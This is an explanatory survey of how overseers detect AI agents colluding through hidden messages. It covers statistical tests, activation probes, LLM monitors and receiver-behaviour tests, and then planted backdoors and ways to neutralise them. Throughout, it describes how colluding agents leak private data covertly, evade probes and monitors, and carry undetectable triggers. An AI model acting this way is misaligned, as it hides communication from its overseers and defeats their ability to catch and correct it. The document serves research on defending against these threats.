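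How much a leak changes a sentence's overall frequency depends on how the honest agent uses that sentence. Suppose half the patients have the diagnosis, and the honest agent writes the sentence in 2% of its messages regardless of diagnosis. A leaking agent that reserves the sentence for patients with the diagnosis, and has plenty of drafts to choose from, will write it for about 4% of them and none of the others, so the overall frequency is still 2%. If the honest agent instead writes the sentence for 3% of patients with the diagnosis and 1% of those without, its overall frequency is also 2%, but the leaking agent's rates become 6% and zero, for an overall frequency of 3%. The overseer can see that increase without knowing anyone's diagnosis.

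The theorem gives an exact result for a balanced case, in which the private bit is a fair coin flip on every route and each draft is equally likely to stand for either value. The result depends on $d$, the total variation distance between the honest agent's joint distribution of bit and message and the one it would have if its messages were unrelated to the bit. With $k$ drafts, the total variation distance between leaking and honest messages is $(1-2^{-k})d$. With 16 drafts the factor is 0.99998, so the overseer's evidence is almost exactly as strong as the dependence between the honest agent's messages and the bit.

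The number of messages a test needs depends on another measure of difference, the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2=\sum_m\frac{(S(m)-C(m))^2}{C(m)},$$

where $S$ is again the suspect's distribution. For the agent that posts "busy" 70% of the time instead of 50%, this is 0.16. If it posted "busy" 60% of the time, the divergence would be 0.04, so halving the shift divides it by four. Pandey and colleagues prove that the number of independent messages the overseer needs is of the order of $1/\chi^2$. With a divergence of 0.01, for example, their bounds imply that no test can catch leaking agents 50 percentage points more often than it accuses honest ones on fewer than 70 messages. The best test is sure to achieve this with 832.

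Better privacy in honest agents helps dishonest ones avoid detection. If honest messages reveal nothing about the private bit, then in the balanced case the leaking agent's messages have exactly the same distribution as honest ones, and no test of the messages can tell them apart. Pandey and colleagues estimated that a model instructed to keep administrative details out of its messages still revealed about 0.26 bits of information about the private bit, compared with 0.74 when they asked it to include the details. Nearly a fifth of the messages that were supposed to omit the details stated one of the forbidden values outright. The informed test in their experiment relied partly on these failures to follow the instruction, and would have had less information to use if the model had followed it more closely.

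### How well the tests did

The experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open language model, and 64 made-up incident records. In 8,192 test rounds, the leaking agent chose among 16 drafts, and a public rule recovered the private bit every time. The leaking agent routed 98.60% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% for the honest agent. A second set of honest messages scored 98.69%, so the overseer could not detect the leak from the agent's routing.

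Pandey and colleagues compared tests by their AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of leaking messages that a test flags against the share of honest messages it wrongly flags, across all possible thresholds. The AUC equals the chance that the test ranks a random leaking message above a random honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Test | Messages per score | AUC, agent choosing among drafts | AUC, agent preserving the distribution |
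|---|---|---|---|
| Format and length | 1 | 0.504 | 0.503 |
| Character patterns | 1 | 0.490 | 0.490 |
| How surprising the text is | 1 | 0.496 | 0.495 |
| Informed test | 1 | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Informed test | 16 | 0.972 | 0.540 |
| Test given the code and the true private bit | 16 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The generic tests in the first three rows were no better than guessing. Good results on other tasks are no reason to expect better results here. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (2026), an evaluation of defences against hidden messages in model output, points out that software for telling human from machine writing is designed for a different task. Here, the honest and the leaking messages both come from the same model.

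The informed test used the leaking agent's rule for choosing drafts to calculate how much more likely each message was under that rule than under honest sending. On single messages, it reached an AUC of 0.645. Pandey and colleagues calculated from the honest messages alone that no test could exceed 0.671, so a more capable monitor could have done only slightly better.

An AUC of 0.972 over 16 messages is close to perfect, but it averages over all thresholds, including ones that would flag far too many honest agents. At the threshold Pandey and colleagues set in advance, the test caught 36 of 64 leaking batches and wrongly flagged 1 of 64 honest ones. One false alarm in 64 is too few to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be as high as 8%. Even if the measured rates held, almost three quarters of the alarms would be false if one batch in a hundred were leaking.

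The informed test also scored each message against all 64 records that could have been behind it, which an overseer could seldom do. Nobody can list every medical record that an assistant might have read, and the computation grows with the length of the list.

The last column of the table covers an agent that matches the honest distribution of messages on each route exactly or almost exactly. Its private bit could be recovered in 97.72% of rounds, while the informed test's AUC over 16 messages fell to 0.540 (95% interval 0.450 to 0.633, which includes the 0.5 expected from guessing). Pandey and colleagues built the test for the other agent and didn't retrain it, so this result alone doesn't show that every test would fail. The theorem shows that for an agent that matches the distribution exactly in independent rounds. This agent used estimated frequencies, so it may have left a small trace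 that a test with many more messages could detect.

### Looking for an unknown code

The informed test compared two known distributions. Such a test needs, up to a constant factor, one over the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions in messages. For small differences, the squared distance is roughly proportional to chi-squared. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) extends the formula to overseers that care more about one kind of error than the other.

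An overseer that knows what honest messages look like, but not what the colluding agents changed, may need far more messages than one that knows both. *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (Onak, 2009) gives a simple example. Honest messages are spread evenly over $n$ possibilities, while the suspect uses only a random half of them. If the overseer knows which half, seven messages are enough, because seven honest messages would all fall in that half less than 1% of the time. If it doesn't, no message looks suspicious until one repeats, which takes on the order of $\sqrt n$ messages. For messages with 40 bits of entropy, which is not much for a written reply, $\sqrt n$ is about a million.

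More generally, the overseer needs on the order of $\sqrt n/\epsilon^2$ messages to notice a total difference of $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is twice the total variation distance. *Identity Testing for Stochastic Languages* (2025) describes this bound as tight and says that tests on unlimited sets of strings have received very little attention. If the overseer must also learn the honest distribution from samples, a test in *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016) needs on the order of $n^{2/3}/\epsilon^{4/3}$ messages when $\epsilon$ is large. For 40-bit messages, that is around a hundred million.

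These are worst cases, and language is more predictable than an even spread. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) uses this predictability to check whether a commercial service is running the model it advertises, by comparing its answers with a reference model's. But the method is less reliable when only some answers differ. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) mixed outputs from a compressed model into those from the original. When 20% of the outputs came from the compressed model, the test flagged a difference about 5% of the time, the same as its false-alarm rate. Running the same model on different software could also trigger the test. Colluding agents that hide something in one message out of five might be just as hard to detect this way.

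The overseer must also know accurately enough what honest traffic looks like. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) studies tests in which some samples come from outside the assumed distribution. If the share of these stray samples is small compared with the squared Hellinger distance, the overseer needs about as many messages as before. If it is not, slightly underestimating the share can make the test little better than guessing. The paper constructs distributions over three outcomes for which such an underestimate pushes the sum of the two error rates towards 1, the same as for guessing, however many samples arrive. This example is deliberately extreme, but milder failures are common. In the routing experiment, the surprise test produced 14% false alarms instead of the intended 5% because Pandey and colleagues had set its threshold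 on data without repeated texts.

### The square-root law

Colluding agents that can't match the distribution of honest messages can lower their risk of detection by hiding less. The amount they can hide safely grows only with the square root of their traffic, so they have to hide less per message as traffic grows. Andrew Ker, a computer scientist who studied hidden messages in digital images, sets out this square-root law in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010).

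In the simplest version, the traffic is $n$ independent binary symbols, and hidden content changes the chance of being a 1 for about $m$ of them. The overseer counts the ones. The hidden content shifts the expected count in proportion to $m$, while the typical random variation in the count is proportional to $\sqrt n$. If $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$, the overseer can make the rates of false alarms and missed detections as small as it likes when $n$ is large enough. If $m$ grows more slowly, no detector does much better than guessing when $n$ is large.

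Suppose honest sellers post "busy" half the time, and altered posts say "busy" 70% of the time. If 1,000 of 10,000 posts are altered, the expected number of "busy" posts rises by 200, or four times the standard deviation of about 50. With a million posts, the standard deviation is 500, so 10,000 altered posts produce the same rise of four standard deviations. A hundredfold increase in traffic therefore allows only ten times as much hidden content at the same signal strength, and the share of altered posts has to fall from 10% to 1%. This agrees with the chi-squared rule, under which cutting the alteration rate to a tenth cuts the divergence to a hundredth, so it takes a hundred times as many messages to get the same evidence.

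*The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends the law beyond such simple traffic to sequences in which each symbol depends on the one before. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), Ker and three colleagues tested three real methods of hiding data in images against four detectors and reported that the results followed the law closely. The law also holds, under mild conditions, when hidden content is spread over many separate images, although Ker noted in 2010 that nobody had a good practical way of pooling the evidence. Someone overseeing many agent conversations has the same problem of pooling evidence across them.

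Better information reduces how much a sender can hide from the overseer, but the limit still grows with the square root of the amount of traffic. In *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026) study a radio signal hidden beneath a public one. The overseer subtracts its best estimate of the public signal and examines what is left. The size of the hidden message can then be proportional to $\sqrt n$ times the variance of the remaining noise, so halving this variance halves what can be hidden. Their proof requires that the overseer know the variance. They note that lasting uncertainty about noise or interference can let a sender hide information at a constant rate, in which case waiting for more traffic no longer helps the overseer.

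The law does not apply to perfect hiding, where safe capacity grows in direct proportion to traffic. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) therefore warns against treating the law as universal, and attributes the disagreement to researchers' different views of which hiding methods are realistic. The square root law was a sensible assumption for photographs because nobody knows the exact distribution of images a camera might produce. The law also limits AI agents that use crude codes or model honest traffic poorly, but an overseer can't rely on it against agents that can sample from their own honest distribution.

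## Detection with more evidence than the messages

A proof that honest and colluding transcripts have the same distribution applies only to the transcripts. In the example of two coins that may be glued together, the total variation distance between glued and separate coins is 0 for someone who sees only one coin, but 0.5 for someone who sees a single toss of both. An overseer who reads only the messages sees one coin. The other coin might be the activity inside the agents' models, the facts the sender knew, or what the receiver does next. Colluding agents can't easily get rid of all this evidence, because a hidden message is useless unless it changes something in the receiver.

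### Reading the agents' activations

As a language model processes text, it computes numbers called activations, which determine the next word. An overseer that runs the agents on its own computers can record these activations. A *probe* is a small classifier that uses an agent's activations to predict some property of the agent, such as whether it is colluding. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026) applied probes to groups of agents and built NARCBench, a set of simulated tasks for testing collusion detectors.

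The researchers trained the probes on committee discussions in which four agents debate a choice, such as which of two patients should receive a donated liver, and then vote. In half the runs, two agents have secret instructions to push for the weaker option and can plan together in private beforehand. The researchers discarded 14 of the 50 collusion runs because the agents hadn't clearly colluded. They recorded activations $z$ at the end of each agent's public messages and found the direction $d$ that best separated colluders from honest agents. Each agent's score is $s = z\cdot d$.

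An overseer that doesn't know which agents might be colluding has to combine the four scores into one. Rose and colleagues compared five rules. One takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest, so scores of 2.1, 1.7, 0.3 and −0.1 give 1.9 − 0.1 = 1.8. A third ignores the scores and measures how similar the agents' activations are. The other two train another classifier on the whole group's scores or activations. No rule is known to be best in general, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how much each one stands out.

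The table gives the range of AUCs across the five rules. The probes' training data included no examples of the new tasks or the card game.

| Model | Committees | New kinds of task | Card game with hidden signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | 0.40–0.99 |

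In the new tasks, agents tried, for example, to slip a security flaw past code reviewers or to slant a news story. Detection was clearly worse on these tasks than on committees. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best rule caught only 38% of colluding groups. Detection was also harder in larger groups. The best AUC for Qwen3-32B on the new tasks fell from 0.88 with two colluders among four agents to 0.64 with two among eight.

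The top of each range somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice, because an overseer has to choose a rule before it knows which one works. The rule that compares activations was the best for GPT-OSS-20B on the card game, with an AUC of 0.99, but it did no better than guessing for Qwen3-32B on the new tasks. To choose well, an overseer would need labelled examples of collusion in the new setting, which it probably doesn't have.

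### The card game

The card game is the NARCBench scenario most like the prisoners' problem. Four agents play blackjack and chat between hands. In the collusion runs, one player counts cards and uses small talk to signal to a partner when to bet high. Each pair invents its own code in private before the game. There are 20 games with collusion and 20 without.

Rose and colleagues also gave the table talk to language models acting as monitors, with varying amounts of help:

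| Monitor | Help provided | Colluding games flagged | Honest games flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | None | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description of the threat | 3 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Qwen3-32B | Description and card-counting examples | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | None | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description of the threat | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Description and card-counting examples | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
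| Claude Sonnet 5 | Committee examples | 11 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Without help, neither monitor did noticeably better than guessing. But Claude Sonnet 5 separated the games perfectly after seeing examples of card counting that used different codes. The evidence was therefore in the text, and the agents' codes were far from undetectable in the theorems' sense. The last row is the fairest comparison with the probes, because the probes had also learned only from committees. In that row, the monitor caught 11 of 20 colluding games, while the best probe rule for each model separated the games almost perfectly.

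These samples are small, so a detector with no false alarms in 20 honest games could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 14%.

### Instructions or decisions?

In NARCBench, all of the colluders and none of the honest agents had instructions to collude. The model has already processed those instructions when the probe records its activations, so the probe may be detecting the instructions rather than the collusion. Rose and colleagues checked for accidental differences by training a probe to separate two random halves of the honest agents, which it couldn't do. But neither half had instructions to collude, so this check can't show whether the original probe detects the instructions or the collusion.

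*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* tests the two explanations using agents that receive the instructions but refuse to follow them. The NARCBench method couldn't tell these agents from colluders (AUC 0.46). A reimplementation of another published detector, which looks for agents whose internal state drifts from normal, flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers. A new probe trained to separate the two groups had an AUC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 when the researchers removed the instructions from the text the model processed.

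The decision to collude does seem to leave some trace. In another experiment, every agent received the same prompt and chose whether to collude. A probe trained on these choices reached an AUC of 0.73 with the instructions removed, although as a monitor it caught only 45% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. In a third experiment, the researchers trained the collusive goal into the model's weights, so no prompt mentioned it. Probes trained only on instructed agents still detected these colluders with an AUC of 0.995. The probes may have detected the goal or some other trace of the extra training.

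Detection also depends on when the test is run. After the committee has voted, a rule that just checks for votes for the colluders' option has an AUC of 0.990, but the same rule detects nothing before the vote, when the overseer could still prevent the harm. Reading the discussion doesn't help much, because in 57% of attempts no colluder publicly argued for the target option before the vote. The best text-based detector in the study caught 5% of attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

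A detector of instructions is still useful, because an overseer will want to know if someone has told two agents to collude, even if both agents refused. But it will also flag agents that behaved well, and it may miss collusion that nobody ordered. Rose and colleagues tried their probes on pairs of agents that had to approve or reject each other's work, but a software bug kept the agents from seeing enough of the work to judge it. In 229 of 480 rounds at least one agent approved the work anyway, and only two of those rounds contained any written reasoning about colluding. The probes' AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.73. Some of these approvals may have been poor judgement rather than collusion, so a low score is hard to interpret.

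### What the receiver does with a message

In the card game, an overseer can also compare the bets with the cards. The signallers' partners bet more when the cards were favourable, with an average correlation of 0.42 between their bets and the card count. The average for all other players was close to zero. But the correlation varied from −0.88 to 0.95 between games, and in a game of eight hands, a player who ignores the count will show a correlation above 0.5 about one time in ten. A high correlation also doesn't prove that there was a signal, because everyone could see the cards and an honest player with a good memory could have counted them alone.

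To find out whether the message made the difference, the overseer can check what the same message does for someone who doesn't know the code. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, turn this idea into a measure. They compare the receiver with a *sentinel*, a trusted agent of similar ability that doesn't know the code. For each agent, they define the usable information in a message $Z$ as the improvement in its best achievable performance $U$ on some task:

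$$I = U(\text{with } Z) - U(\text{without } Z).$$

The *steganographic gap* is the receiver's improvement minus the sentinel's, $\Delta = I_{\text{rec}} - I_{\text{sen}}$. Suppose both agents solve 40% of a set of programming problems on their own. With the message, the receiver solves 90% and the sentinel 60%. The receiver improves by 50 percentage points and the sentinel by 20, so the gap is 30 points, and 60% of the receiver's improvement was unavailable to the sentinel.

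The overseer can compute the gap without knowing the cover distribution, and the gap can be positive even when the message is perfectly hidden. In controlled experiments, Anwar and colleagues found that the gap varied systematically with the strength of the encoding and the ability of the monitor. But the overseer has to choose the right task and the right sentinel. If the hidden message concerns prices and the task is about programming, the gap will be near zero. If the sentinel is a worse reader than the receiver, the gap will be positive even for an ordinary, honest explanation. The gap is also an average over many tasks, so the overseer can calculate error rates only after fixing a threshold and a number of tasks.

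Denamganaï's test doesn't require choosing a task, because it measures what the receiver does in its own job. In the simulated market where a remark's first letter tells a partner to keep or lower its price, the test takes a logged prompt that the partner received and rewords the last message without changing its meaning. It runs both versions many times and measures the total variation distance between the partner's two distributions of price decisions. If the partner always keeps its price after the original but does so only 40% of the time after the rewording, the distance is 0.6. The test then repeats the procedure with an outsider, a fresh copy of the same model without the partner's private instructions and notes. The result is the partner's distance minus the outsider's, corrected for each agent's ordinary randomness.

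An outsider has no reason to care about the first letter of a remark, so only a partner that knows the code should react to the rewording. The results fit this prediction:

| What the two sellers had | Partner's reaction minus outsider's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.015 | −0.086 to 0.042 |
| Joint bonus | −0.012 | −0.126 to 0.095 |
| Joint bonus, intention stated openly | −0.100 | −0.224 to 0.000 |
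| Joint bonus and code | 0.590 | 0.411 to 0.748 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agreed | 0.480 | 0.317 to 0.640 |
| Code, with a stated intention that disagreed | 0.525 | 0.298 to 0.737 |

By comparison, the language-model monitor flagged 9 of the 10 markets without collusion but only 6 of the 10 with a joint bonus and a code. It did worse than chance because the honest sellers openly discussed minimum prices, while it could not detect the code.

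The intervals in the table are for averages over 40 decisions from ten markets, so they don't give the error rates for judging a single market. Each average also took 1,840 replies from the model, which is far more computation than one monitor needs to read the log. The test conditions were also favourable, because a script wrote the signaller's remarks and, in a preliminary check, the partner followed the code in 35 of 36 hours.

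The test misses any code that depends on a message's meaning rather than its wording. If a remark about demand means "keep your price" and a remark about supply means "lower it", a faithful rewording preserves the code, and the partner reacts the same way to both versions. Several of the codes agents invented for the card game relied on the kind of remark an agent made, so the test might well have missed them. The test can also miss a convention that both agents have from their shared training, because the outsider is a copy of the same model and would have it too.

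### One colluding pair in a thousand

Suppose one pair of agents in 1,000 colludes, and a test catches 95% of colluding pairs while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. Among 100,000 pairs, 100 collude, and the test catches 95 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 honest pairs, so about 2% of its 5,090 alarms are correct.

For half its alarms to be correct, the test would need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Demonstrating that rate takes about 3,000 honest runs without a false alarm, and the card game had 20. At this base rate, the NARCBench result on new tasks, 38% caught at a 1% false-alarm rate, would give 38 correct alarms for every 999 false ones.

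Testing again helps a lot if the tests' errors are independent. A second test with the same error rates, applied only to the pairs that the first flagged, would leave about 90 colluding pairs and 250 honest ones. After a third test, about 86 colluding and 12 honest pairs would remain, and 87% of the alarms would be correct. But the errors often won't be independent. A probe that reacts to an honest agent's confidential instructions will probably react to them every time.

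Rose and colleagues describe a way to accumulate evidence without deciding in advance how many interactions to observe. After each interaction, the overseer calculates how many times more likely the evidence is if the agents are colluding than if they are honest, and multiplies these ratios together. For honest agents, the expected value of the product stays at 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees that the probability of the product ever reaching $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 0.1%, the overseer waits until the product reaches 1,000. This takes ten interactions if the evidence from each is twice as likely under collusion as under honesty. The guarantee requires an accurate model of the evidence honest agents produce, and Rose and colleagues leave large-scale tests to future work.

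### Agents that adapt and models the overseer can't open

A model of honest agents can become inaccurate when their work changes. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* reports that a threshold set to guarantee a certain false-alarm rate no longer did so when the prompts were worded differently, although the paper also gives a way to restore the guarantee.

Colluding agents may also behave differently because they expect a test. When Rose and colleagues told agents that someone was evaluating them, the AUC of the rule that compares the highest and lowest scores fell from 0.89 to 0.82. They also cite a follow-up in which Das and colleagues warned colluders about the probe. The AUC barely changed, but the probe caught fewer colluders at a fixed threshold. This can happen when all agents' scores fall together, because colluders still rank above honest agents but fewer of them reach the threshold.

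These experiments only warned the agents, and training could help them evade detection more effectively. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* cites evidence that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade probes, and in principle a planted backdoor can stay hidden even from someone who can read every weight. A receiver can also defeat the rewording test by checking whether a message came from its partner and ignoring the hidden content if it did not.

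Access is often the more immediate problem. The provider of a model that both agents use can record activations and replay prompts, but a marketplace where competing firms bring their own agents can usually do neither. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation that uses only messages, timing and tool calls. For example, it checks whether what the agents write is related to who wins each of a series of auctions. To judge whether this relationship could be a coincidence, it shuffles the agents' identities many times and repeats the calculation. An honest supplier with low costs will also win more often than the shuffled data predict, so the detector needs examples of honest agents with similar differences between suppliers for comparison. Its error rates are unknown because all the performance figures in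 the paper are placeholders for experiments that haven't been run yet.

The detector's theoretical limit is known, however. If $\epsilon$ is the relative entropy between everything the overseer sees from honest agents and everything it sees from colluding ones, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits), then at a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ no test can catch more than

$$\alpha + \sqrt{\epsilon/2}$$

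of the colluding agents. With $\epsilon = 0.005$ and a false-alarm rate of 1%, this is 6%. Timing and tool calls help only if they increase $\epsilon$, and an overseer often sees only part of the traffic. If it sees a quarter of the colluders' messages and each contributes equally and independently to $\epsilon$, it can catch at most 3.5%.

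## Removing backdoors without finding them

Two agents can also collude through a backdoor, which is planted behaviour that a model shows only on inputs chosen by whoever planted it. For example, someone can train a seller's agent to keep its price high whenever another agent's remark contains a certain phrase. The agents then need no shared key, because the seller's agent learned its response to the phrase in training. The remark can look ordinary, and the agent behaves normally in every test that doesn't include the phrase.

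The trigger can also reach an agent without a direct message. *BackdoorAgent* (2026) models triggers that enter through an agent's plans, stored memories or tool outputs and then spread to later steps. According to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026), an image caption that one model writes, or even an error message, can set off a dormant backdoor in another. The trigger can be a situation rather than a phrase. *Topology-Conditioned Backdoors* (2026) studies a model trained to write secure code when it works alone and vulnerable code when it infers that other agents will use the result.

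### What an overseer can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that it can be infeasible for an overseer to find a backdoor by examining a model before using it. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly so that the model approves it. Testing the model on past applications does not reveal the backdoor, because applications that trigger it practically never occur by chance.

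A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell the backdoored model from one that honest training would have produced. The practical meaning of this definition depends on what the program can access.

In the *black-box* case, the overseer can only send inputs to the model and read its answers. If one-way functions exist, every training procedure has a backdoored version that such an overseer can't detect. The proof uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The overseer would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Seeing some inputs that trigger the backdoor wouldn't help it make new ones. However, an overseer that can read the model's code might notice the signature check, because the construction doesn't hide it.

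In the *white-box* case, the overseer also has all the model's weights and training data. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a backdoor can be undetectable in this case for only two simple kinds of model, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks, both with a single hidden layer. In the Fourier case, the company runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a bank that verified everything except the source of randomness would still miss the backdoor.

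Later work has extended the white-box results:

| What the overseer sees | Models covered | Why it can't detect the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Any classifier | One-way functions |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier features | Hard lattice problems |
| Weights and training data | Random ReLU networks with one hidden layer | Hardness of sparse PCA, a statistical problem |
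| Weights | Deep networks with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions | Nearly identical distributions |
| Weights | Certain pre-trained image classifiers | Hardness of sparse PCA |

The fourth row comes from *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026). The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models is small, so even unlimited computing power would hardly help the overseer tell them apart. The overseer could search for the weakness that the backdoor exploits, but would find similar weaknesses in honest models too. This backdoor has a more limited effect than the bank's. It lets its owner find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly the same. Bogdanov and colleagues also report that the 2022 Fourier backdoor gave its owner no real advantage, because others could efficiently find altered inputs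 that worked even better.

The last row comes from *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026), which concludes that researchers should invest in neutralising backdoors without identifying them.

None of these white-box results covers the language models that agents run on. Bogdanov and colleagues mention an extension to language models, but it relies on a form of program obfuscation that is far from practical.

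Overseers are better placed when an attacker plants the backdoor by poisoning a language model's training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter only through the labels on training examples. The model learned the trigger rule from those examples, so an overseer with as many labelled examples of its own can learn it by running the same training. In experiments on four language models, one rule was too hard for the overseer to reconstruct, but the attacker couldn't install it either.

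The overseer still has to get examples of the trigger, which can be difficult. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a language model whose known trigger was a literal deployment tag. The method produced similar phrases, such as "you are now deployed", but none of them set off the backdoor.

### Two repairs that can fail

Further training won't always remove a backdoor that an overseer can't find. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into a slightly larger one that gives the same answers but that gradient descent, the standard training method, can't change at all. If the original had a backdoor, the new network will keep it however long the overseer trains it this way.

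Another option is randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of an input, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. This works if the attacker's alteration is small compared with the noise. An attacker that knows the noise level can make a larger alteration, or can corrupt the model's answers on every input near the target. Those inputs are such a small share of all possible inputs that the model's overall accuracy barely changes.

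### A calculator that is sometimes wrong

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found a way to neutralise some backdoors without detecting them (*Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, 2024, in the proceedings of STOC 2025). They compare it to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you know they are there. The method builds on random self-reduction, a technique from the 1980s that replaces a question with several random ones whose answers determine the original answer.

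Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to 15% of all additions and subtractions, scattered at random. You want to compute 595 + 1431, the sum that Vafa (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, used in slides for a lecture at MIT. If the calculator gets this sum wrong, asking again won't help. Instead, you choose a random number, such as 802, and make three calls:

1. 595 + 802 = 1397
2. 1431 − 802 = 629
3. 1397 + 629 = 2026

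The random number cancels out, so the result is correct if all three calls are. Each fails 15% of the time, so the chance that at least one fails is at most 45%. You then repeat the process with new random numbers and take the majority answer. Even if every attempt had a 45% chance of failure, the majority of 101 attempts would be wrong only about 16% of the time, and the majority of 1,001 attempts less than 0.1% of the time. You never find out whether the calculator gets 595 + 1431 wrong. (In the formal version, numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so adding a random number to 595 makes every result equally likely.)

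The example works only if the errors are scattered at random, and an attacker wouldn't do that. If the calculator handles a million different numbers, the attacker could corrupt every addition that starts with 595. This would affect only one addition in a million, but the first of the three calls would always fail. To defend against an attacker, the input to each call must be chosen at random from *all* possible inputs.

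### Random lines

A backdoor can be removed without finding it when the model is supposed to compute a polynomial. Alam and Saalmann (2026) explain the method in *Backdoors in ML*, their notes on Vafa's lecture, using arithmetic that wraps around at a prime number. The polynomial has degree $d$ in $n$ variables, and the attacker can choose which inputs the model gets wrong, up to a fraction $1/(3(d+1))$ of all inputs.

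To evaluate the polynomial at a point $x^*$, the overseer picks a random direction $b$ and asks the model about the points

$$x^*+b,\quad x^*+2b,\quad \ldots,\quad x^*+(d+1)b.$$

Each point is equally likely to be any input, so each answer is wrong with probability at most $1/(3(d+1))$, and all $d+1$ answers are correct at least two thirds of the time. Along this line, the polynomial has one variable, and $d+1$ correct values determine it. The overseer can therefore calculate its value at $x^*$ without running the model on $x^*$.

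Suppose the model should multiply two numbers, with results that wrap around at 101, and the overseer wants 3 × 5. Multiplying two numbers is a polynomial of degree 2, so the method needs three answers and can tolerate errors on a ninth of all inputs. With the random direction (10, 20), the overseer asks for 13 × 25, 23 × 45 and 33 × 65. The correct answers are 22, 25 and 24. For any polynomial of degree 2, three times the first value minus three times the second plus the third gives the value at the starting point. Here that is 66 − 75 + 24 = 15. Corrupting 3 × 5 and every product near it wouldn't be enough for the attacker, because the random direction spreads the questions over all inputs. To control the answer reliably, the attacker would have to corrupt a large share of all inputs, and the overseer would notice that in an ordinary accuracy test.

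The method also needs few calls to the model. For a polynomial of degree 3 in 100 variables, each attempt at evaluating it with random lines takes four calls. To learn the polynomial from scratch, the overseer would have to estimate as many as 176,851 coefficients.

Most models work with ordinary real numbers, which don't wrap around. A point on the line might then fall outside the range of inputs the model can handle, and evenly spaced points are no longer uniformly distributed. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore developed a way to choose points on a line through $x^*$ so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly random over the permitted range.

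In high dimensions, almost all such points are far from $x^*$, so small errors in the model's answers become large errors in the result. For a linear function of $n$ variables, the theorem guarantees an answer within $\delta$ if the model is accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. With 100 variables, a typical error of 0.001 could grow to 2. Few trained models are precise enough for polynomials of degree $d$, where errors can grow by a factor of the order of $(nd^2)^d$, or roughly 160,000 for degree 2 in 100 variables, ignoring constants.

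### What counts as clean

The overseer can't define a clean model as one that is always right, because honest models make mistakes too. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead require that the result hardly depend on which model the attacker supplied. Let $D$ be the task, meaning the distribution of inputs and correct answers, and let $\mathcal G_f$ be the distribution of cleaned models that the method produces from a supplied model $f$. The method is secure if there is an ideal distribution $\mathcal G_D$, which depends on the task but not on $f$, such that

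$$\mathrm{TV}(\mathcal G_f,\mathcal G_D)\le\mu(s)$$

for every $f$ with an error rate below some fixed limit. Here TV is the total variation distance, and $\mu(s)$ becomes negligible as the overseer puts in more effort $s$. The cleaned model must also be accurate, and cleaning must cost less than training a new model.

A backdoor is undetectable when honest and backdoored models have indistinguishable distributions. This definition of removal requires the models to be indistinguishable after cleaning too, which helps the overseer. If cleaning gives nearly the same results whatever the attacker supplied, the attacker has almost no influence over them.

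The overseer needs only one security assumption, about the task. It can check the supplied model's accuracy on a random sample of trusted examples, regardless of how the attacker built the model.

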